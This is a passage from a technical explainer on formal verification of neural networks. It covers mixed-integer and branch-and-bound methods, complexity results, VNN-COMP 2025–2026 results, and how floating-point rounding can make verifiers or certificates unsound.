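### Mixed-integer programming

The second approach hands the entire problem to an optimizer that accepts whole-number variables. For each neuron whose sum z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, it introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

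h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions give h = z. If a = 0, the first and third give h = 0. The four conditions together therefore describe ReLU exactly.

The optimizer starts by letting a take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. The largest h this allows is u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from linear relaxation. On the example network, this first step therefore gives m ≥ 0.5 again, and requiring a to be 0 or 1 raises the bound to 1.5. Tighter limits l and u bring the first bound closer to the final one, so α,β-CROWN, which uses this method on small networks, first computes the limits with its own tuned relaxation.

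### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Most of the leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which means splitting a problem into cases until a cheap bound settles each one. To prove m ≥ q, the main loop is:

1. Put the whole problem on a list. An attack usually runs first, in case there is an easy counterexample.
2. Take a batch of cases from the list and compute a lower bound on m for each one by linear relaxation.
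3. Drop every case whose bound is at least q, since it is proved.
4. Evaluate the network at promising inputs from the remaining cases. If one gives m < q, stop and return it as a counterexample.
5. Split each remaining case in two and put both halves back on the list.
6. If the list is empty, return "proved". If time runs out, return "unknown". Otherwise go back to step 2.

On the example network with q = 1, the loop needs five bounds:

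```
whole square            m >= 0.5    split h1
  h1 off                m >= 1.5    proved
  h1 on                 m >= 0.5    split h2
    h2 off              m >= 1.5    proved
    h2 on               m >= 1.5    proved
```

Each bound takes little more computation than a pass through the network, and a graphics processor can compute thousands of them at once. Solving a linear program for each case would give tighter bounds but would not run nearly as well on this hardware.

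The relaxation bounds a case over the entire input region, so it can pick a point that does not belong to the case. Suppose someone wants an upper limit on m when both neurons are on. There m = 3.5 − 2·x1, which reaches 5.5 on the square at x1 = −1. But at x1 = −1 the neurons are not both on. Since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0 in this case, adding them to m can only increase it:

m ≤ 3.5 − 2·x1 + (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 3.5

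This is the exact maximum. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the multipliers on these extra terms, which are both 1 here. The program adjusts them by gradient ascent along with the slopes α, and any nonnegative multipliers give a true bound. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are conditions that link several neurons and exclude combinations that no input produces.

### Which neuron to split next

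The order of the splits can determine whether a verifier finishes in seconds or times out. A common rule first gives every undecided neuron a quick score for how much its relaxation could be loosening the bound. The score multiplies the neuron's influence on the margin by the largest gap between ReLU and the relaxation's upper line. This gap occurs at z = 0 and equals −l·u/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2 the gap is 1, but for l = −0.01 and u = 2 it is only about 0.01, so splitting that neuron would barely tighten the bound. The rule then takes the few neurons with the highest scores, computes quick bounds for both halves of each, and splits the neuron whose worse half has the best bound.

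The example network shows a weakness of looking only one step ahead. Splitting h1 leaves the worse half at 0.5, where it started, and by symmetry so does splitting h2. Neither split appears to help on its own, but together they finish the proof. Newer rules compare pairs or longer sequences of splits, which takes more computation per decision but can avoid many cases.

A verifier can also split the input region. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. Cutting the example square into four equal squares gives bounds of 1, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, which is just enough to prove m ≥ 1. Splitting inputs would never prove m ≥ 1.5, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1), however small, leaves h2 undecided, and its bound stays slightly below 1.5. Splitting neurons reaches 1.5 after two splits. But splitting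 inputs works for any activation function, and it suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

### How hard the problem is

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the on/off patterns account for both halves of that statement. A counterexample is quick to confirm, because its pattern reduces the question to one linear program. The problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The SAT ReLU problem set, which Edoardo Manino built for the annual competition, uses such an encoding. One way to do it is:

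1. Give each true/false variable an input between 0 and 1.
2. For a clause such as "p or q or not r", add a neuron ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Let the first output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y1 ≥ 1 means that every clause is true.
4. For each variable p, compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 only if p is 0 or 1. Let the second output y2 be the sum of these.

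An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 solves the puzzle. If no such input exists, the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier that always answered correctly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The encoding has two conditions on the outputs, while branch and bound works with one number. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this is no restriction. Two numbers a and b are both at least 0 exactly when

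−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0

so two more neurons combine the conditions into one. With an extra input to handle strict inequalities, the same trick covers any combination of linear conditions on the outputs, and the network grows only in proportion to the length of the property. They also cite a result that verification becomes PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still, for networks with short integer formats and properties about individual bits. Exact integer arithmetic therefore does not make the problem easier.

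### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's question

On/off cases do not help with sigmoid or tanh, because no finite set of cases makes a smooth curve linear. Whether a program can always decide if a guarantee holds for such a network depends on whether a program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Tarski raised this second question in the 1950s. Such a program exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, but the question was still open when Isac and colleagues published their result in 2023.

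Their theorem covers networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function, NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). A program can decide all properties of these networks exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction is short: y = sigmoid(x) means the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, so a method for statements with exponentials also handles sigmoid networks. The other direction rebuilds multiplication and the exponential out of network parts:

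1. For x between 0 and 1, take the number that sigmoid maps to x, subtract twice the number that tanh maps to x, and add NLReLU(x). All the terms cancel except ln(x).
2. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln(x) directly.
3. Requiring ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(c) forces c = a·b, which gives multiplication of positive numbers. Negative numbers need a few extra cases.
4. Requiring ln(y) = x forces y = e^x.

The first step needs NLReLU, which few networks use. So for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the paper shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but not that a positive answer is necessary. Whatever the answer, verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite.

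In practice, the difficulty arises only when the lowest margin of a sigmoid network is exactly q. If the lowest margin is above q, splitting the inputs finely enough proves it, and if it is below q, a search eventually finds a counterexample. Neither process finishes if it equals q. Delta-complete solvers avoid this problem by allowing a small error in the output.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best picture of how these methods perform. According to Kaulen and colleagues, eight teams entered in 2025 and seven finished. The problems were grouped into 16 regular and 9 extended sets, and a set is regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a set may total at most six hours. The organizers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Tools earn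 no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The tool with the most points on a set scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so every set counts equally, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems. Its unsolved problems were concentrated in a few sets:

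| Problem set, 2025 | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Photos in 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

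A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons keep a fixed sign. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain attention. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets also leave out every problem that basic linear relaxation can solve. The percentages for these two sets therefore describe problems chosen to be hard, and would be higher on a random sample.

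Progress has been clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. In the original study, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 round, presented in Lisbon in July. α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344.0 out of 2,400 on 24 regular sets and solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It solved 80% on CIFAR-100, though the images may have been a different sample. The runner-up, with 2,278.6, was Vibecheck, a newcomer that two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results for it. On the 60 problems from the six classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. When α,β-CROWN first ran on those 60 problems, 18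 timed out after 1,000 seconds and another 18 took more than 100 seconds.

The 2026 results also show roughly how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then linear relaxation with tuned slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The two tools differ in other ways too, but most of the gap is in proofs, where splitting should help most.

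### Wrong answers and disagreements

Running the network on a reported counterexample should settle a disagreement between two tools, but in 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and not on another, because of rounding. They published two sets of scores. The exact check, which determined the official ranking, required the violation to appear on their own machine. The looser check accepted a counterexample that came within 10^−6 of a violation. For some tools the choice made an enormous difference:

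| Tool and problem set | Proofs credited, exact check | Points, exact check | Points, looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, SoundnessBench | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA, SoundnessBench | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |
| NNV, CIFAR-100 | 190 | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| SobolBox, safeNLP | 795 | 6,950 | −54,170 |

All 50 problems in that year's SoundnessBench had planted counterexamples, so the 30 proofs by NeuralSAT and CORA were false. They still earned points because the official scoring had no rule for using the right answers, which the organizers knew. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the organizers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so "proved" and "violated" both earned full points on at least 19 problems. This may be because NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox does not claim to be sound. It samples inputs, searches near the extremes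 and returns "proved" if the values it finds satisfy the property. α,β-CROWN showed that only 433 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties hold, so hundreds of SobolBox's 795 proofs were false.

The looser check can also be unfair, because relaxing a constraint can turn a true property into a false one. For 2026 the organizers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and scored counterexamples according to the network's output. An exact violation earns full points and counts against any tool that returned "proved". An output within 10^−4 of a violation also earns full points but does not count against any tool. Contradictory answers can still both score, but only in these borderline cases.

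A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right answers earn. In 2026 the verifier nnenum solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, but one incorrect result cut its score on that set from 98.4 to 90.3. Reporting bugs can also lower a score. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute error that produced invalid counterexamples. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to require a checkable proof with every "proved" result, which would also expose false results that no other tool contradicts.

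## Keep rounding errors out of the verifier's own arithmetic

The methods so far prove statements about the real-arithmetic network, but most programs that implement them compute in float32 or float64. Even when the formulas are right, rounding can make a computed bound slightly wrong, and the verifier's answer can depend on the sign of that bound.

Suppose a lower bound on a margin is the sum of four terms, which the program adds from left to right in float32:

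16,777,216 + 1.5 − 16,777,218 + 0.25

The exact sum is −0.25, which proves nothing about the intended class. The machine gets a different result:

1. The first number is 2^24, and float32 numbers above it are 2 apart. The sum 16,777,217.5 falls between two of them and rounds to the nearer one, 16,777,218.
2. Subtracting 16,777,218 leaves 0 instead of −0.5.
3. Adding 0.25 gives 0.25.

Only the first addition rounded, but that made the bound positive, so the verifier returns "proved". Scores this large are rare, but dividing all four terms by 2^24 gives the same problem with numbers near 1, where the exact sum is about −1.5 × 10^−8 and the computed one is +1.5 × 10^−8.

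Longer sums can have larger rounding errors. When a program adds n numbers in float32, the error is at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.006. The actual error is usually far smaller because the errors partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

### False results from working verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to the commercial solver Gurobi. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small photos, and for each network picked 32 images that MIPVerify had verified as robustly classified. Starting from these, they searched for images that MIPVerify only just accepted, and then for a permitted change that made the running network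 give a different answer. They ran each network in five ways and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photos. Of the 82, 32 used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

Those counterexamples come from networks running in float32, so the 82 cases mix errors in the verifier with errors in the network. In some of them, MIPVerify's result may have been correct for the real-arithmetic network.

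CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, did better in the same study. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the borderline ones, because its bounds are so loose that the proof fails before rounding errors matter. This protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that a specially designed network could mislead a solver-based complete verifier too. Toby Murray describes such networks as containing a backdoor, where certain trigger inputs change the network's answer while the verifier still reports robustness. This matters most to someone who accepts networks from strangers because a verifier approved them.

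As of July 2026, still only a few verifiers rigorously accounted for rounding, according to Tsao and Talbot's workshop paper *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. PyRAT does, but only when it runs on a CPU.

### Round outward

The standard remedy is to compute an interval and round its lower limit down and its upper limit up at every step. Here is the sum from above, in float32:

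| Operation | Lower limit, rounded down | Upper limit, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1.5 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 |
| subtract 16,777,218 | −2 | 0 |
| add 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The exact value, −0.25, lies inside the final interval. The verifier must use the lower limit, −1.75, so it returns "unknown". This bound is true but much weaker than the exact one.

Outward rounding also restores the soundness condition for interval bound propagation, which ordinary rounding can break.

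In linear relaxation, the program also rounds the coefficients of the lines. For the upper line over a ReLU, it can round the slope in either direction and then choose an intercept large enough to keep the line at or above the graph at both ends of the range, which makes the line valid in between too. Only the intercept has to be rounded up. According to Jia and Rinard, DeepPoly and a related earlier method already kept upper and lower rounding limits in 2018 and 2019, at least for networks that compute their weighted sums directly.

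The main drawback is speed. Changing the rounding direction on a processor takes time, and a verifier that alternates between upper and lower limits may do it constantly. Tsao and Talbot gave PyRAT nine problems with a limit of five minutes each, and in its sound mode it finished one. PyRAT's faster version for graphics processors is not guaranteed to be sound because it relies on PyTorch, where a program cannot choose the rounding direction. One workaround is to round as usual and then move to the next floating-point number down for a lower limit, or up for an upper limit. This is sound because ordinary rounding is never off by more than half the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, but it takes extra operations and makes the intervals slightly wider.

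Outward rounding can also make a verifier incomplete. If the lowest margin is exactly q, the computed lower bound will usually stay slightly below q no matter how many cases the verifier splits, so it will keep returning "unknown".

### Exact fractions and longer numbers

A verifier could avoid rounding entirely by computing with exact fractions, but these get longer with each layer. Multiplying two numbers with 24 binary digits gives a product with up to 48, and each further layer adds about 24 more. After ten layers a value needs at least 264 digits, which makes the computation slow but manageable.

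Division makes exact fractions grow even faster, because it introduces new denominators that can multiply together when the fractions are added. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 71/105. The upper line for a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), so every undecided neuron can introduce a new denominator. Solving linear equations exactly can produce even larger numbers. For 1,000 equations with 24-bit integer coefficients, the numerators and denominators of the solution can reach about 29,000 bits.

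Exact solvers for mixed-integer programs exist, but Jia and Rinard doubt they would be fast enough for neural networks. They also point out that the verifier has to set up the problem exactly. For example, a mixed-integer encoding includes the condition h ≤ u·a, where u is the upper limit on a neuron's sum. If rounding made u slightly too small, this condition would exclude inputs at which the neuron reaches its true maximum, and even an exact solver would be solving the wrong problem.

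As a compromise, a verifier can use intervals with adjustable precision. It still rounds outward, but it can repeat an undecided calculation with more digits. Zhou and colleagues, whose framework for robust classifiers covers the limits of computability, used such intervals to bound Lipschitz constants. They call their method validated but not scalable. They argue that slow methods like this are useful for checking fast ones, and they report inaccuracies in an earlier method that had a sound theory but ran in ordinary floating point.

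### Recheck a fast answer

Finding a good bound takes much more work than confirming one, so a verifier can search for the bound in fast, inexact arithmetic and redo only the last step exactly or with outward rounding.

Linear relaxation proved m ≥ 0.5 on the example network by using h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, each with weight 1. Suppose a fast solver returns weights of 0.999 and 1 instead. The exact recheck goes like this:

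1. Multiply the first inequality by 0.999, which gives 0.999·h1 ≤ 0.4995·x1 + 0.4995·x2 + 0.999.
2. Write the margin as m = 3.5 − 0.999·h1 − 0.001·h1 − h2, and substitute both inequalities. The result is m ≥ 1.501 − 0.9995·x1 + 0.0005·x2 − 0.001·h1.
3. Use the known ranges x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ −1 and h1 ≤ 2. This gives m ≥ 0.499.

The bound is slightly below 0.5 but true, because any nonnegative weights give a true bound once the leftover terms are included. The solver's errors can only loosen the bound, as with errors in the slopes and multipliers in α,β-CROWN. A sound version of α,β-CROWN could tune those slopes and multipliers in float32 and carefully recompute only the final bound for each case. Jia and Rinard expect conservative bounds based on directed rounding to be more practical than exact solving. The recheck is also simple enough to do in a small separate program that people can prove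 correct.

### Why a tolerance is not a proof

An easier practice is to leave a margin for rounding error, for example by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, or by accepting a bound only if it exceeds 10^−5. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the margin. The error depends on the network, since larger intermediate values bring larger rounding errors. They also cite a case in which MIPVerify returned NaN for networks with some connections removed, a problem that a margin doesn't fix.

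A tolerance becomes part of a proof once someone proves the total rounding error stays below it. For the sum of 1,000 terms above, a computed bound of 0.01 would be enough, because the rounding error is at most about 0.006.

### Gram iteration

Lipschitz certification needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm, and Gram iteration supplies one. Start with W_0 = W and repeatedly compute

W_(k+1) = W_kᵀ · W_k

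After k steps, add up the squares of all entries of W_k and take the root of order 2^(k+1).

The result is never below the true spectral norm. A matrix stretches space by factors σ1, σ2 and so on along perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of these, σ1. The squared entries sum to σ1² + σ2² + …, so the square root of that sum is at least σ1. Each step squares all the factors, which makes the largest one dominate, and the final root undoes the squaring. With r nonzero factors, the bound after k steps is at most σ1 times r^(1/2^(k+1)). For r = 1,000 and ten steps, the bound is at most 0.34% too high.

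This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but repeated squaring causes problems on a computer. A norm of 10 becomes 10^64 after six steps, far beyond the largest float32 number, so a program must rescale along the way. Exact fractions roughly double in length at each step, so 24-digit weights would need more than 24,000 digits after ten steps. Murray mentions a verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic and computes spectral norms too slowly to work at scale, probably in part because its fractions grow this way.

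Rounding after every step and accounting for the error helps. If the n×n matrix G is WᵀW after rounding, and each entry is off by at most e, then the norm of WᵀW is at most the norm of G plus n·e. The program can continue with G and add the correction when it takes the roots, rounding up each time.

### Test verifiers on problems with hidden counterexamples

Few verifiers come with a proof that their code is correct, so people also test them. To create problems with known answers, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. It keeps the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, and includes 260 ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false.

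They tested four verifiers, with two versions of Marabou:

| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | All 10 planted problems on two networks with average pooling, when splitting neurons |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 30 planted problems on one tanh network and two transformers |
| PyRAT; Marabou, 2024 version | None, though neither handled the transformers |

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in a library that both tools use, not from rounding. The library treated every average-pooling layer as if it moved its window by the window's full width. The library's developers fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi.

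The benchmark is probably too coarse to catch rounding errors. When the researchers deliberately broke two verifiers by shrinking their input region and intermediate bounds, the first false proof appeared only after a reduction of at least 26%. The training also aimed to make the planted inputs fail by up to 0.01, far more than a typical rounding error.

The 2026 competition used 60 problems of this type, some of which were provable. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN had 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one penalty. In their results, Vibecheck had 14 proofs, 39 counterexamples and no penalties. NeuralSAT had eight penalties, some of which may not have been for false proofs.

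A false proof can go unnoticed if nobody has planted a counterexample in the problem. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of small vision transformers, and its results later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at these problems, and nobody has shown that any of its results are wrong. But no tool found a counterexample in that set, so an error could have gone undetected.

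Once developers know that a verifier gave a wrong answer, they still have to find the bug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work. It repeatedly simplifies a network, for instance by fixing a layer's ReLUs as on or off and merging it with the next layer, and keeps each change only if the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer. In tests on four verifiers suspected of errors in the 2021 competition, it shrank the networks by 96.8% on average.

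### Continuous constraint programming

Tsao and Talbot propose a different kind of verifier, JET, which uses outward rounding throughout. It treats every input and neuron as an unknown with an interval and every step of the network as an equation between unknowns. Unlike ordinary interval bound propagation, it uses each equation in both directions, so the condition on the output can narrow the inputs. On the example network, a search for an input with m ≤ 1 goes like this:

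1. If m ≤ 1, then h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. Neither neuron exceeds 2, so each is at least 0.5.
2. So x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.5. On the square, this forces x2 to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and x1 to be at least 0.
3. With these smaller ranges, neither neuron exceeds 1.5, so each is at least 1.
4. Now x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 1, which leaves only x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.
5. At that point h1 + h2 = 2, which contradicts h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5.

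This proves m > 1 using only intervals and no splitting, whereas ordinary interval propagation gave only m ≥ −0.5. On harder problems JET also splits the widest input range in two and tests the midpoint of each box as a possible counterexample. Once a box is narrower than 10^−6, JET stops processing it and can no longer return "proved".

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine of the 100 SAT ReLU problems, which encode logic puzzles. They switched off the other tools' attacks to compare only the solving methods. α,β-CROWN returned "proved" for two problems that have counterexamples, though for one of them this happened only on the CPU. PyRAT's GPU version returned "proved" for both. In the encoding described earlier, a puzzle's solution meets the output conditions with no margin, so even a tiny error could produce a false proof. The experiment doesn't establish that rounding was the cause.

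JET found counterexamples for those two problems and timed out on the other seven. It made no mistakes, but it proved no properties, so this is weak evidence that it is useful as a verifier. NeuralSAT answered eight of the nine, and Marabou six.

They also compared Gurobi with IBEX, an older interval solver, on six equations that don't come from neural networks. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals that IBEX guarantees to contain a solution, but by no more than about 3 × 10^−14. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, though an error this small would matter only in an extremely close case.

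### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without computing bounds on the network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the network returns class A on noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then A remains the most common class for every input within a straight-line distance s·z of the original, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Since p is estimated from samples, the guarantee can be wrong by chance. If all 100,000 samples return A, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the distance is about 3.8·s. At that confidence level, 10,000 such guarantees could include about ten false ones.

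The sampling also has to be numerically sound, because the theorem assumes real-valued noise and a computer adds rounded noise to a rounded input. For example, suppose a contrived classifier with ten inputs returns A exactly when every input is a multiple of 2^−24, and s = 1. When all ten inputs are 1, float32 rounds every noisy input to such a multiple, so all samples return A and the method certifies a distance of about 3.8. The point where all ten inputs are 0 is only 3.16 away, but small noise values keep their finer digits there and only about 5% of samples return A, so the certificate is false. More samples would not help. One remedy is to restrict the noisy inputs to a fixed grid, draw the noise from an exactly known distribution on that grid, and prove the distance for that distribution. The program must also round p and the final distance down.

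## Carry the guarantee over to the network as it runs

Suppose someone gives the example network's first neuron a bias of 2^24 and subtracts 2^24 again after the ReLU:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2^24) − 2^24

In real arithmetic the sum inside the ReLU is always positive, so h1 is x1 + x2. The margin becomes 3.5 − (x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and its minimum on the square is still 1.5. A sound and complete verifier for real arithmetic would therefore prove m ≥ 1.

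In float32 the margin depends on which numbers the program adds first. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^−6 the calculation goes like this:

| | Exact | Add x1 + x2, then the bias | Add x2 + the bias, then x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum inside the ReLU | 2^24 + 1.015625 | 2^24 + 2 | 2^24 |
| h1 | 1.015625 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.984375 | 0.984375 | 0.984375 |
| m | 1.5 | 0.515625 | 2.515625 |

When the program adds x1 and x2 first, the sum with the bias lies slightly past the midpoint between 2^24 and the next float32 number, 2^24 + 2, so it rounds up. When the program adds x2 to the bias first, 2^−6 is too small to change 2^24, and adding 1 then has no effect either, as in the earlier calculation of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

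So "m is at least 1" is true for the real-arithmetic network but false for a deployed network that adds x1 and x2 first. It is true for a deployed network that uses the other order, because h1 then never exceeds 0 and m is at least 1.5 at every float32 input. Both programs are reasonable implementations of the same formula, but a proof about the formula doesn't apply to either of them.

### The deployed verification problem

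Szász and colleagues define a separate problem for the network as it runs. They call everything about the hardware and software that can affect the computed numbers the environment. Some environments vary from run to run, so the deployed network r assigns to each input x a set of outputs, r(x), which contains every output with a nonzero probability. With margins as outputs, the guarantee is

for every representable x in the region and every z in r(x), z ≥ 0

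This version has fewer inputs to cover than the real-arithmetic version, but each input may have many outputs. Neither version implies the other. Rounding can push a small positive margin below 0, or turn a slightly negative margin into exactly 0, which is safe under their definition.

A verifier that is sound for the real-arithmetic problem may be unsound for the deployed one, even if it rounds outward at every step. A sum of four constants is enough to see why:

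1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24

When float32 computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right, every intermediate result is exact, so interval arithmetic in that order returns [2, 2], which is correct for the real sum. But a program that starts with 2^24 and adds the 1s before subtracting 2^24 loses both 1s to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment that allows every order of addition and uses IEEE-754 numbers with one fixed rounding mode. In any such environment, there is a sum for which the verifier, adding in some order, computes an interval that misses a possible output. The result covers both interval arithmetic and linear relaxation, because every network contains sums and linear relaxation reduces to interval arithmetic when the inputs are constants.

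Szász and colleagues also prove that if the verifier adds in the order that produces the lowest possible output, its lower limit is valid for every order. A verifier is therefore sound for a deterministic program if it follows the same order with the same number format and rounding rules. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the worst one. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest, or by absolute value, doesn't always find it. They suspect that the search is NP-hard, because a very similar problem is.

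### A test of eight verifiers

To check whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues prepared versions of a digit classifier that behave normally in some environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another was sensitive to the order of additions, and running it in PyTorch on a graphics processor showed how little control users have over that order. Its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

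They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A correct verifier should prove robustness for none of them:

| Property of the environment that triggers the failure | Configurations with false proofs |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 10 of 10 |

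Four configurations may have passed the third test by luck, for instance because their intervals were unusually wide. None of the eight environments in the study triggered the failure of the network in the last row, so the false proofs there concern an order that is possible but that nobody observed.

Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the environment. They also designed their networks as an attacker would, so the test doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

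### False certificates for ordinary networks

Toby Murray investigated that question for the Lipschitz test, which accepts an input when its margin exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the radius ε. Murray tested a certifier by James Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so a false certificate can only come from rounding in the network. The Lipschitz constant usually overstates how fast the margin can fall, but it was unclear whether this would leave enough room to absorb the rounding.

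A certified guarantee does not always hold for the network as it runs. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that lie within ε of each other and get different classes in float32, although the certifier had certified one of them at radius ε. The search found such pairs for three naturally trained classifiers, of digits, clothing and small photos, and stopped at 30 pairs per network. The radii were tiny, from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. They were larger in float16, which is less precise, at about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3, and smaller in float64, which is more precise, at about 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15.

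Murray then searched for false certificates under realistic conditions, starting from real test images at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and allowing only images with 8-bit pixels. The search found none. Rounding errors can invalidate a certificate only if they exceed the slack with which the input passed the test plus the amount by which the Lipschitz constant overstates the change in output, and in these networks they are far too small. The search can miss counterexamples, so its result is strong evidence but not a proof.

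The last experiment used the same method as the section's example on a larger scale, adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and biases in the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic almost nothing changes, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the standard radius that the float32 network classified differently. With slightly larger biases, 204 certificates for the clothing classifier (2.5%) and 370 for the photo classifier (7.9%) were false. The certifier's calculation does not distinguish these networks from the ordinary ones.

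### Bound the gap between the two networks

If the deployed margin is within E of the real-arithmetic margin everywhere in the region, then a proof that the real-arithmetic margin is at least q + E also proves that the deployed margin is at least q. Existing verifiers can supply that proof, so the remaining task is to compute E.

The rounded network itself has no useful Lipschitz constant. In the example network with the bias of 2^24, adding x1 and x2 first gives a float32 margin of 2.5 at (1, 0) and about 0.5 at (1, 2^−23). The margin falls by 2 over a distance of about 10^−7, so the constant would have to be at least 2^24, or about 17 million. Rounding creates steps in the output, and a step stays the same height however close together the two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding error separately.

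#### From one operation to one layer

The starting point is the standard model of rounding, with an extra term for results very close to zero:

computed result = (exact result) × (1 + d) + e

For float32, |d| is at most u = 2^−24 and |e| is at most 2^−150, with e = 0 for additions. A neuron with n inputs adds n products of a weight and an input, so by the earlier limit for long sums, the total error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term from the e's. The exact factor in place of n·u is (1 + u)^n − 1.

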